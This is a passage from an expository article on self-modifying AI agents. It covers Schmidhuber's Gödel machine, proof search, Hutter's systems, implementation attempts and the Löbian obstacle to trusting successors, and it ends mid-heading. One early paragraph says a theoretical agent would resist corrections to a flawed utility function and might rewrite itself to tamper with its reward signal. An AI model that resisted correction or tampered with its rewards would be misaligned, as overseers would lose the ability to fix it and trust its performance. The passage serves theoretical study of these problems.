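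Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will score exactly as well on its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. Self-rewrites therefore neither harm nor help such an agent, because it already makes perfect decisions and thinking takes no time in the model. The result supports judging a successor by the agent's present utility function, but it does not show that the strict target theorem will ever be true. A self-rewrite can help only an agent that has some weakness, such as a 4-step cycle where 3 steps would do.

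Judging by the present utility function also preserves any mistakes in it. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot forgot to subtract points for damaged parcels. A successor with the corrected function would drive more carefully and deliver fewer parcels, so the incumbent would judge it worse. Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist such corrections. They also note that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to send high rewards without a win. In Schmidhuber's typical case, where utility is the sum of the reward signals received, a rewrite that led to such tampering could satisfy the target theorem.

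The theorem about realistic agents also depends on perfect decisions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount of utility, ε. The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts rewards by a factor of γ, less than 1, for each step of delay. They prove that by step t, self-rewrites may have reduced the agent's expected future value by as much as ε/γ^(t−1), up to everything it could have earned. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the start to the maximum of 100 after about 920 steps.

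This is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also find that small errors in the agent's beliefs or utility function do not grow in this way if its decisions are otherwise perfect. The growth comes from discounting, which gives a large loss in the distant future so little weight in the present that even a nearly perfect agent may accept it.

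Demanding a proof would prevent the agent from mistakenly accepting a rewrite that lowers its utility, but it would not remove the discounting. Suppose a successor would earn 0.01 more than the incumbent immediately, the same amount from then until step 1,000, and nothing afterward. With γ = 0.99, everything the agent could earn after step 1,000 is worth at most 100 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.004, today. This is less than the immediate gain of 0.01, so the target theorem is true, and the agent could prove it and switch. Schmidhuber's typical utility function has no discounting, so an incumbent that used it would reject this successor if the incumbent expected to earn more than 0.01 after step 1,000.

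## The case for proving first: the Gödel machine

A computer can check a proof quickly even when the behaviour it covers would take a lifetime to observe. If a proof about a successor has a million lines and each line takes 1,000 steps to check, a computer running a billion steps a second can check the whole proof in one second. Schmidhuber bases his case for the Gödel machine on this difference. He describes it as trying to replace slow tests with faster proofs of their results, wherever those results are predictable.

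Proof has the greatest advantage over trials when disasters are rare. No agent can establish within its own lifetime, by trials alone, that a successor will probably avoid a fatal accident, but a proof can sometimes do so. Suppose a delivery robot breaks down if its battery falls below 5%, and no single action uses more than 1%. The successor's code lets the robot act only if the charge is at least 6%, and otherwise keeps it still until somebody charges it. If the charge is at least 5% at one step, it will therefore be at least 5% at the next. The proof is the same length whether the robot runs for 100 steps or 100 billion, and the robot doesn't have to risk a flat battery to obtain it. But the proof depends on the assumption that no action uses more than 1%. If a worn battery loses 3% in cold weather, checking the proof again will not reveal the problem.

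Proof also avoids the risk of accepting a useless successor by chance, a risk that grows as an agent tests more successors. If the agent's formal system is sound, its hundredth proof is as reliable as its first. The agent only has to prove which choice is better, so it can often use rough bounds instead of exact predictions.

### The machine's cycle

Schmidhuber's machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher. Bas Steunebrink, an IDSIA researcher who was trying to build the machine, said in an interview that the two run in parallel, with a scheduler dividing the computer's time between them (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). The searcher can read and rewrite the solver, the scheduler and itself.

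The machine repeats the following cycle:

1. The solver acts in the world and collects reward.
2. Meanwhile, the searcher writes a candidate switchprog, the program that would carry out a rewrite, and tries to build a proof that running it is worthwhile.
3. If the searcher proves a target theorem in time, check() sets the switchbit.
4. Switchprog takes control and rewrites some or all of the software, after which the new software runs.

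The searcher doesn't have to review a finished proof for mistakes, because it can't write an invalid line. Schmidhuber gives it only six instructions that affect the proof. One adds an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to two earlier lines. If the rule does not fit those lines, the machine abandons the attempt. A third deletes lines to free memory. The other three choose the switchprog, turn an observation of memory into a theorem, and run the final check.

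In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explains that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine when somebody loads the right software, and that a Gödel machine cannot compute anything other computers can't. But searching for proofs takes time away from acting. If the searcher gets half the computer's steps and never finds a proof, the solver only ever has the other half to work with.

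### The global optimality theorem

For his main theorem, Schmidhuber assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the formal system is consistent. He then proves that whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later. He calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

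The proof is short. The target theorem states that running the present switchprog is better than continuing to search, where the value of searching includes the value of every switchprog the searcher would later find and use. If waiting for one of them were better, the theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber argues that a consistent system could not have proved it.

The last step needs a stronger assumption than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, a robot whose axioms are consistent but overstate its battery life may prove that a successor with longer delivery rounds will earn more, switch to it, and run out of power during the first round. For the theorem to hold, the system must be sound, at least in what it proves about switching.

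If the system is sound, the theorem is correct, but "globally optimal" only compares the present rewrite with what this searcher would do next, not with every program that exists. In the earlier example, the incumbent has a 4-step cycle, and a possible successor has a 3-step cycle but no searcher of its own. Switching to that successor immediately earns 33,316 rewards over 100,000 steps. Suppose the incumbent's searcher would find a program with a 2-step cycle only after 80,000 steps. Waiting for that program would earn 29,975 rewards, so switching to the 3-step program is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. But a machine that happened to try the 2-step program first could have earned 49,975.

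Schmidhuber overstates the result in the Serious Science lecture by saying the proof implies that no better alternative rewrites exist. In this example a better one exists, but the machine would not find it soon enough. He makes only the narrower claim in his written theorem.

The theorem also applies only to rewrites that take place. If a machine's axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem, it will never rewrite itself, so the theorem will still hold but the machine won't improve. Whether a Gödel machine improves therefore depends on whether its searcher finds proofs, and how soon.

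### How the machine searches

Schmidhuber's searcher generates what he calls proof techniques, short programs that write proofs, instead of trying every possible proof in order of length. A short program can write a long proof. For instance, a proof that two programs give the same answer to all 256 possible requests needs at least 256 lines if it treats each request separately. With only two ways to continue at each line, there are 2^256 candidates, or about 10^77. A program that loops through the requests and writes the lines for each might need only 12 instructions. A language with 10 different instructions has 10^12 programs of that length.

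The searcher assigns each proof technique w a probability P(w). In Schmidhuber's example, P(w) = K^(−l(w)), where K is the number of different instructions in the language and l(w) is the number of instructions in the technique. If the language has 10 different instructions, a technique that is three instructions long has a probability of 1/1,000.

The search proceeds in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. It clears each technique's temporary results before starting the next. The table shows how many whole steps techniques of different lengths receive when K = 10.

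| Length of technique | Probability | Phase 7 | Phase 10 | Phase 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 instructions | 1/100 | 1 | 10 | 10,485 |
| 3 instructions | 1/1,000 | none | 1 | 1,048 |
| 6 instructions | 1/1,000,000 | none | none | 1 |

Short techniques get most of the time, but every technique eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The searcher has to interleave the techniques because it can't determine in advance which will stop. If it ran each technique to completion before starting the next, an endless loop could use up the machine's lifetime.

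Schmidhuber uses programs that mark their own end, so none is the beginning of another, and the probabilities of all the techniques therefore add up to at most 1. This means that running techniques takes at most 2^i steps in phase i, and fewer than 2^(i+1) steps in all the phases up to the end of phase i. A technique that needs f steps to write its proof will succeed in the first phase where 2^i is at least f/P(w), so the whole search takes fewer than 4f/P(w) steps, apart from the clearing up. This assumes that the technique would work whenever the searcher started it, which may not be true if it reads changing inputs.

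The search finds a technique of 3 instructions that needs 1,000 steps in phase 20, after at most about 2.1 million steps, which is reasonable for an unguided search. But with 20 instructions, 1/P(w) is 10^20. If the technique also needs 1,000 steps, the search finds it in phase 77 and may take up to 3 × 10^23 steps. A computer running a billion steps a second would need almost 10 million years to run that many steps. Many candidates will crash early, which saves some time, but there is no reason to expect it to save nearly enough.

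Schmidhuber describes this search as having an optimal order of complexity. If the best technique takes f(k) steps to write a proof of difficulty k, his searcher takes at most a constant multiple of f(k), and the constant does not grow with k. Computer scientists often ignore such constants because they want to know how running time grows with the size of a problem. But an agent with a single lifetime can't ignore a constant of 10^20. Schmidhuber recognises this, and notes that the machine's utility function, unlike the usual notation for running time, takes every step into account.

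One of two ways to make the constant smaller is to give the searcher useful knowledge at the start. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add as axioms. Suppose adding an instruction to the language that applies one such theorem shortens the technique from 20 instructions to 8. The language now has 11 instructions, so 1/P(w) is 11^8, or about 214 million. If the technique still needs 1,000 steps, the search takes at most about nine minutes instead of 10 million years. But this helps only if the designer has guessed which knowledge the proof will need.

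After the searcher finds its first proof, it can also store the technique that worked and spend half its time on new techniques that build on it. If the next proof needs the old 20 instructions and three more, the searcher has about 1,000 extensions to try instead of 10^23 complete programs. Later proofs may therefore be much easier to find than the first, which the machine has to find without this help.

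### Searchers that cannot improve themselves

Marcus Hutter had earlier designed two systems that use proofs to choose among programs. Schmidhuber considers them the most closely related to his machine. The main difference is that neither can rewrite its own proof searcher.

The first, HSEARCH, solves well-defined problems such as splitting a whole number into its prime factors. It searches proofs in order of length for programs that provably give the right answer for every input within a stated time limit. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever program has the best proven limit for the number it has to factor. Apart from a fixed delay, HSEARCH takes at most slightly longer than the fastest program that provably solves the problem. If that program takes an hour, HSEARCH can be set up to take less than 36 seconds more, plus the delay. The delay is the same for every input,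 so it hardly matters for a large enough number, but it may be enormous.

HSEARCH also proves more than it needs to. Someone who wants to factor one number doesn't need a program that works for every number. A Gödel machine would have to prove only what affects its utility.

AIXI(t,l), the second system, is a reward-seeking agent. Before acting, it examines every proof of up to L bits to find programs that never overestimate their own future reward. These programs may be at most l bits long and use at most t steps per action. At each turn, the agent runs all the accepted programs and takes the action recommended by the one that predicts the highest reward. Since the agent has proved that these programs never overestimate, it can rely on that prediction as a minimum.

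The preparation takes on the order of L × 2^L steps. With L = 100, which allows for a proof only about a dozen characters long, this is about 1.3 × 10^32 steps. At a billion steps a second, it would take 4 × 10^15 years, roughly 300,000 times the age of the universe. Choosing each action is also slow. If l = 30 and t = 1,000, the agent may have to run a billion programs for 1,000 steps each, which takes about 18 minutes at the same speed.

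These overheads are permanent, because both systems keep the same search procedure forever. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could escape them by proving that a faster procedure is better and switching to it. This is a real advantage in principle, but the machine must find that first proof with its original searcher, which has a large constant overhead of its own. Being able to rewrite the searcher will help only if the original searcher can prove early on that some rewrite is worthwhile.

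### Which rewrites might have short proofs

Schmidhuber thinks such proofs exist in some cases. He imagines a Gödel machine that uses AIXI(t,l) as its first problem solver, in a world where pressing a lever gives the maximum reward every time. AIXI(t,l) would earn nothing during its long preparation. With axioms that describe the lever, the machine could prove that it should abandon the preparation and start pressing. But the axioms already contain the solution, and few agents operate in a world this simple.

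His example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is more realistic. Suppose the subroutine takes up 20% of the searcher's time and the rewrite takes 1,000 steps. Doubling the subroutine's speed saves one step in ten, so the searcher makes up the lost time after about 10,000 steps, a small fraction of a life of 10 million steps.

Even here, saving time does not guarantee more reward. If the searcher uses the saved steps to look for more proofs, the machine has to show that the searcher might find something useful. That raises the problem of trusting the searcher's later proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. The machine could avoid some of this by giving the saved steps to the problem solver, which would then have more time to earn reward while the search continued at its old pace. The machine would still have to prove that the solver can use the extra time, which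 is plausible for a program that plans delivery routes but less so for one that mostly waits for orders.

Schmidhuber lists other small changes the machine might make, such as altering how it divides time between solver and searcher or the order in which it tries proof techniques. It might also make the solver store information about past events and run experiments, if it could prove that the knowledge would probably lead to more reward. He reasonably expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than replacing all the software at once, and that the machine will usually keep some form of proof searcher. His examples show what a useful proof might be about, but he does not write out the proofs, and the examples do not show that his searcher would find one in time.

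### Attempts to build the machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber made the most direct attempt to build a Gödel machine. By 2011, they had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run a first implementation in self-referential code. In 2012, they were still working towards an actual Gödel machine.

In Muehlhauser's interview the following year, Steunebrink describes Sleight, a system he had built for experimenting safely with such programs. Sleight translates programs written in the language Scheme and lets them inspect and change their own code and variables while they run. A program can cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine.

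Steunebrink had to decide when a program may inspect itself. A machine that adjusts itself at 2 a.m. every day can change anything about itself, but it can't control the timing. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an average desktop computer of the time. By default, the inspected program pauses during the inspection, because otherwise the inspection would change the data being read.

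Steunebrink believed that the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved. This gave the machine access to its own code, but not the ability to prove anything about it. To reason about its own behaviour, the machine would also need a description of Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that Sleight itself runs, and he was still working on how to write one. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the data they reason about doesn't change while they run, and here the data would include the running prover. Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle, and described the implementation as ongoing work.

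He was not very optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to become intelligent. He thought developers might have to spend a lot of time interacting with their systems, occasionally testing and correcting them, much as people raise children. He was therefore also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later presented Holon, a different system that reasons about the properties of a whole from those of its parts.

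Nobody appears to have completed a full Gödel machine by 2026. In their review that year, Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark results. They also find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the level where a system improves its own ability to improve, which is where they place the Gödel machine.

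### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues also propose a theory of what such a system would need. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold", where a program can keep improving itself without human help only if it can reconstruct its own code and simulate what that code does.

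The basic program reads its own source code and simulates it for a limited number of steps. It then evaluates the result and writes a modified version, which runs next. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program can exist. The evaluation could be almost any computable procedure, such as a score in a simulated task.

According to the paper's abstract, these programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine and share its guarantee of global optimality, but the theorem covers only one version. In that version, Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluation step with the Gödel machine's check for a target theorem, replace the modification step with its proof searcher, and add its axioms and utility function. They then prove that the two systems make the same rewrites in the same order. This shows that a Gödel machine can be organised as a program that simulates itself, but the guarantee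 doesn't extend to self-simulating programs that accept changes on some other basis.

Their definition of equivalence also leaves out running time. Suppose the self-simulating program needs 10 real steps to simulate one step of the Gödel machine, and both have a lifetime of 100,000 real steps. If the Gödel machine finds a proof at step 9,200, the self-simulating program finds it at step 92,000, which leaves time for only 800 more simulated steps. A 1,000-step rewrite could be excellent for the Gödel machine, but the slower program would run out of time before finishing it. The guarantee of optimality therefore does not apply to the slower program unless the simulation is fast enough or the axioms describe the slower machine. Zhang and colleagues also repeat Schmidhuber's assumption that consistency is enough to make the comparison of utilities true.

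They do prove that a program needs an internal description of itself if it can compute and carry out any change to any part of its own code and does not receive that code from outside. But a program may not need that much freedom to keep improving. A robot could improve its route planner for years without being able to change the code that starts its motors. The second condition is also easy to avoid, since Sleight gives running programs access to their own source code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such programs do not need the internal description, but argue that relying on outside help makes the programs less autonomous.

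Another of their theorems states that a self-simulating program can eventually turn itself into any other program, including any that is worse than the original. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that works through all possible strings of code until it reaches the desired one.

The paper is more useful on replacing the part of a program that carries out rewrites. Overwriting that part while it is running could leave the program unable to continue. Zhang and colleagues describe a safer procedure in which the program stores the new code as unused data, changes its starting point so that the new code takes control, and only then overwrites the old code. They prove that the program still works after each step, provided the new code can do the old code's job.

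## Why an agent struggles to certify a successor that reasons as it does

When a Gödel machine replaces the code that carries out its rewrites, the new code will prove theorems and act on them, so the incumbent needs a reason to trust proofs that its successor has not yet written. Even if both programs use the same formal system, the incumbent can't prove that everything provable in that system is true, although it already acts on its own proofs there. This limit follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying agents in a 2013 paper and called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

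### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and □φ is the statement "S proves φ", where φ can be any statement. So □φ → φ means "if S proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem is:

If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ

S can prove the statement "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only if S already proves φ.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. It still seems safe to claim that if Peano arithmetic proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if Peano arithmetic could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

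Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that S is consistent. If S proved this, it would therefore also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much like the phrase that prints itself. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then φ", and suppose that S proves □φ → φ. Then:

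1. S proves that if L is provable, then "□L → φ" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. S proves that if L is provable, then "L is provable" is also provable, because S can describe the checking of a proof.
3. Combining these, S proves □L → □φ.
4. S proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is what L states, so S has proved L.
6. S can check that proof, so it proves □L. Together with □L → φ, this gives φ.

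The argument never uses any fact about φ, so it works just as well when φ is false.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Consider a warehouse robot that takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It is thinking of installing a successor that plans better but follows the same rule. The robot cannot predict each of the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument that they will all be safe:

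1. From the successor's code, the robot proves that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then S proves that a is safe.
2. The robot wants to conclude that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.
3. To get there, it needs to prove that for every action a, if S proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove the third statement only if it already proves that every action is safe, including driving into a wall. A sound system cannot prove that, so the robot cannot complete the argument, even though its successor would take only safe actions.

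It is no easier to rule out a single bad action this way. To prove that the successor will never drive into the wall, the robot would have to prove that S contains no proof that doing so is safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if there is even one statement S doesn't prove, S is consistent. The robot would therefore have proved the consistency of S within S, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

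The robot could instead give the successor a separate check that stops the motors near a wall, whatever the successor has proved. It could then prove, without trusting the successor's reasoning, that the successor will not hit the wall. The rule that keeps a delivery robot still when its battery is low works the same way. But a fixed check only covers dangers that the incumbent can describe beforehand, and it doesn't show that the successor will make good choices among the actions that remain.

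Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle alongside their own argument that no gate can classify every possible successor correctly. An engineer can avoid that limit by considering only simple programs, but the Löbian obstacle can arise with a single successor, even an exact copy of the incumbent.

### Seeing a proof and knowing that one exists

The incumbent struggles with proofs that it knows or expects to exist but has not seen. When it can read a proof, it can check each line in S and then act on the conclusion as its own.

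Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system that it uses. The machine knows that the assistant follows the system's rules correctly. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. To accept the statement as true, the machine must get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

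The machine can have the same problem with its own reasoning. It might find a short argument that a statement has a proof, when the proof itself is too long to write out. It has then shown that the statement is provable, but it still cannot act on the statement.

Weaver points out that a programmer could fix both cases by letting the machine act on "this statement is provable" as readily as on the statement itself. But this is not enough when the machine needs to know that a statement holds for every number n. The machine may prove that each case is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement. Safety over a long life has this form, because the agent must be safe at every step.

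Weaver shows that every consistent system of this kind has such a gap. S can prove that every case of the statement "n is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1" is provable. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite check confirms this. If it is, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that case. But if S could infer the general statement from the provability of every case, it would have proved its own consistency.

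### Successors with weaker systems

Löb's theorem does not stop a system from proving that a weaker one is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a chain of systems that uses this fact. The chain can start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as T0. T1 is T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same kind of axioms about T1, and so on. An incumbent using T7 can trust the proofs of a successor using T6, so it can complete the argument that failed for the warehouse robot.

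*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T0 and can no longer justify rewrites in this way. Starting from a higher number allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. An agent can also start with a system that includes all of T0, T1, T2 and so on, which lets it decide later how long its chain should be. But its first successor must use a particular system in the list, such as T1,000,000, and can then be followed by only finitely many rewrites.

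Fallenstein and Soares also treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical program, because the agent still hands control to a future version of itself. If the agent has to justify relying on that version's proofs, it would use up one system at every decision, not only at each upgrade. At one decision per second, enough systems for a million rewrites would last less than 12 days.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. In a game about a many-headed monster called a hydra, the player cuts off one head at a time, and the hydra may grow many more in response. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads in. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, such as 5 or 500, but not for all heights at once. If we add axioms stating that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, we can prove the general result. A successor that went back to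 plain Peano arithmetic could no longer prove it.

A delivery robot is unlikely to need theorems about hydras, so losing the ability to prove them seems less serious than running out of rewrites. The chain of weaker systems also seems not to capture how people reason, since mathematicians who trust Peano arithmetic do not feel obliged to teach their students a weaker system.

### A faster proof checker

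The obstacle also affects upgrades that look clearly beneficial. Suppose an agent runs for 100,000 steps and spends up to half of them examining proposed rewrites, each consisting of a new program and a supposed proof that it is better. The agent takes 1,000 steps to check a proposal, so it can examine 50. A successor that takes only 500 steps per proposal could examine 100 in the same time.

The successor seems better because it has twice as many chances to find an improvement, but the incumbent has to show that none of the 50 extra proposals will lead the successor to make a harmful rewrite. For any one proposal, the incumbent could check the proof and find either that it is invalid or that the new program is better. Checking all 50 would take another 50,000 steps, which is all the steps the incumbent has left.

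The incumbent can't use the quicker argument a human programmer would make, that the successor accepts only valid proofs and so every rewrite it accepts will be an improvement. That argument assumes that the system proves only truths, which the incumbent can't assume. If the extra proposals are varied enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length suggests that the incumbent can certify them all only if it can prove directly that the programs they propose are improvements. But then it could switch to one of those programs without installing the faster checker first.

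This informal argument shows that the agent cannot turn the most obvious reason for wanting a faster checker into a proof. It does not show that a Gödel machine will never improve itself. One complication is that the incumbent only needs to rule out harm from proposals the successor will actually reach, and the successor may make a different rewrite before it reaches a harmful one.

An agent could gain a great deal from such upgrades if it could justify a series of them. Suppose it spends a quarter of its life doubling the speed of its searcher, an eighth doubling it again, a sixteenth on the next doubling, and so on. After ten doublings, it would have just over half of its life left and a searcher 1,024 times as fast, so it could do more searching in its remaining time than the original program could have done in 500 lifetimes.

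### When equivalence is enough

A programmer might object that a faster checker isn't supposed to prove anything new. The agent can compare the code of the old and new checkers to show that they give the same verdict on every proof. It doesn't need to prove that the system is consistent or know that those verdicts lead to truths.

The objection succeeds if the agent uses the saved time for something other than accepting rewrites. In the example, the new checker saves 500 steps on each proposal, or 25,000 steps over 50 proposals. Suppose the successor spends those steps delivering parcels and adopts each rewrite at the same time the incumbent would have. Any harmful rewrite then does equal harm on both paths, but the successor delivers extra parcels. The incumbent can prove that it should switch if it can prove that the extra working time will increase reward without changing the later rewrites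 or their effects.

Proving that the successor is equivalent to the incumbent is no longer enough if the successor uses the time it saves to finish its search early. It would then accept the same rewrites sooner, which is better if they are improvements but worse if they are harmful, because the damage lasts longer. The incumbent must therefore show that the rewrites are improvements, which again requires it to trust the proofs behind them.

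The same problem arises if the successor examines 100 proposals instead of 50. The two checkers would agree about every proposal they both examined, but the incumbent would never have reached the last 50. Two programs that could prove the same things with unlimited time can still behave differently because one is faster.

Proving that a successor is equivalent to the agent also doesn't help when the agent compares the successor with a fixed alternative. Suppose a robot can either hand control to an exact copy of itself or park in its dock, where it will certainly earn 0. A proof that the copy will act as the robot would have doesn't show that either program will earn at least 0. To justify handing over control, the robot therefore needs a reason to trust its own future decisions.

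The agent cannot solve this problem by assuming that its system is consistent whenever it judges a successor. It would then be acting on proofs in a stronger system, the old one plus the new assumption. A successor that followed the same rule would also rely on the stronger system, and the agent has not assumed the stronger system's consistency.

### Limits on the length of proofs

A real proof searcher has limited time and memory, so it will never complete a proof above a certain length. The incumbent might therefore need only limited assurance, such as a proof that S contains no contradiction of length n or less. Unlike a proof of full consistency, this is possible for any particular n, but it has a drawback.

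According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Friedman showed that the shortest proof in Peano arithmetic that it has no contradictions up to n symbols long must itself have length at least n^ε, for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák showed that the length need not exceed a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports a stronger lower bound for one type of proof system, where the length must grow at least as fast as n/(log n)². If we ignore the unknown constant and use base-2 logarithms, ruling out contradictions up to a trillion symbols long would take a proof of at least about 600 million symbols.

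*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the lower limit implies Gödel's second theorem. The statement that S has no contradiction of length n takes only about log n symbols to write. If S could prove its consistency for all lengths, substituting a particular n into that result would give a proof of the statement for n that is roughly as short as the statement itself. For large n, such a proof would be shorter than the lower limit allows.

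A proof of this kind would sometimes let the incumbent rule out a false proof by the successor. Suppose the world is fully predictable and the successor wrongly proves that a rewrite will earn 500 points. The incumbent could in principle write out the computation, find that the rewrite earns only 300, and combine the two results into a contradiction. If it had already ruled out contradictions of that length, it would know that the successor could not have found the false proof. But n would have to be large enough to cover the written-out computation, which may take longer than the agent's remaining life.

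The incumbent can't avoid this difficulty by proving a single statement that covers all length limits. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends Löb's theorem to this case. Roughly, suppose S proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if S has a proof of it within a length limit that grows quickly enough with k. Then S already proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

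Certifying a successor that reasons in a stronger system may require even longer proofs. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Pudlák and others conjecture that when a sufficiently weak system is used to prove that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of length n or less, the proofs must grow faster than any polynomial in n. A reasoner who accepts only the weaker system would then have to read a proof much longer than the contradictions it rules out.

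### A small worked case

The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives a game in which an agent throws away reward because it cannot trust a successor that would have behaved well. A series of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each choose one of three actions:

- Quit, which ends the game and earns 0.
- Explode, which ends the game and earns −10.
- Continue, which earns 2^(−n) for agent number n, plus whatever the next agent's choice leads to.

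If every agent continues, the total from agent 0 onwards is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which approaches 2. If agent 0 continues and agent 1 explodes, the total is 1 − 10 = −9. Agent 0 should therefore continue if it can rely on the later agents, and quit otherwise.

Each agent goes through a list of actions paired with amounts of utility, starting with the highest amount. For each pair, it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action earns at least that amount, and it takes the first action that passes. Suppose agent 1 first checks whether exploding earns at least −5. Exploding earns exactly −10, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and agent 1 moves on to the next pair.

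Agent 0 cannot prove this. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding earns at least −5, and agent 1 would explode. To rule this out, agent 0 would have to prove in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Agent 0 therefore can't prove that continuing will earn more than −9. It can prove that quitting earns 0, so if its list includes that pair, it quits. Quitting loses it at least 1 point, because agent 1 would not have exploded.

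The outcome depends on the order of the list. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every agent begins by asking whether continuing earns some amount a little below the full total of 2^(1−n). If Peano arithmetic proves that all the agents continue, then it also proves that continuing earns at least that amount. The answer to each agent's first question is then yes, so all of them continue. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that all the agents continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that they all continue, and they do.

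So Löb's theorem can sometimes support trust between agents as well as prevent it. But the post describes this solution as fragile. It works if agents first ask whether quitting earns some small positive amount, because a false proof of that would only end the game. It fails if an agent must ask about exploding before it reaches a correct question about continuing. An incumbent could choose a safe order for its own questions, but a successor that searches in a new and better way might not follow that order.

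### Endless delay

The obvious remedy is to add an axiom stating that whatever the successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares examine agents with and without such an axiom. Their agent has a safe default action and a component called the suggester, which looks for a better one. The agent takes a suggested action only if the suggester supplies a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Otherwise, it takes the default.

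The agent may also take an action that installs a successor of the same design. To justify this, it has to prove that:

- the action really does install the successor
- the successor's default behaviour is at least as good as the incumbent's default action
- the successor will do at least as well as its own default behaviour.

The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof that doing so is no worse. If the incumbent can assume that whatever the successor proves is true, it can conclude that the successor will do at least as well as the default. But if both programs use the same proof system, this assumption makes the system inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem implies that the system would prove every possible action to be at least as good as the default, so the agent could justify any action.

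Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger without formal logic, using the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to do nothing now. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

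The reasoning would be harmless if there were a known deadline, because at the last step before it the agent would have no future self to rely on and would have to press the button. The paradox arises because there is no last version of the agent, and each version relies on the next.

If the agent uses ZFC without the extra axiom, it can't trust its future self's proofs, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. But for the same reason, it can't justify installing even an obviously safe successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any repair has to give the agent enough trust to accept good successors, but not so much that it puts off its work forever.

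Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically strike this balance. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but add that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system, designed to avoid the obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

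### Whether the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine

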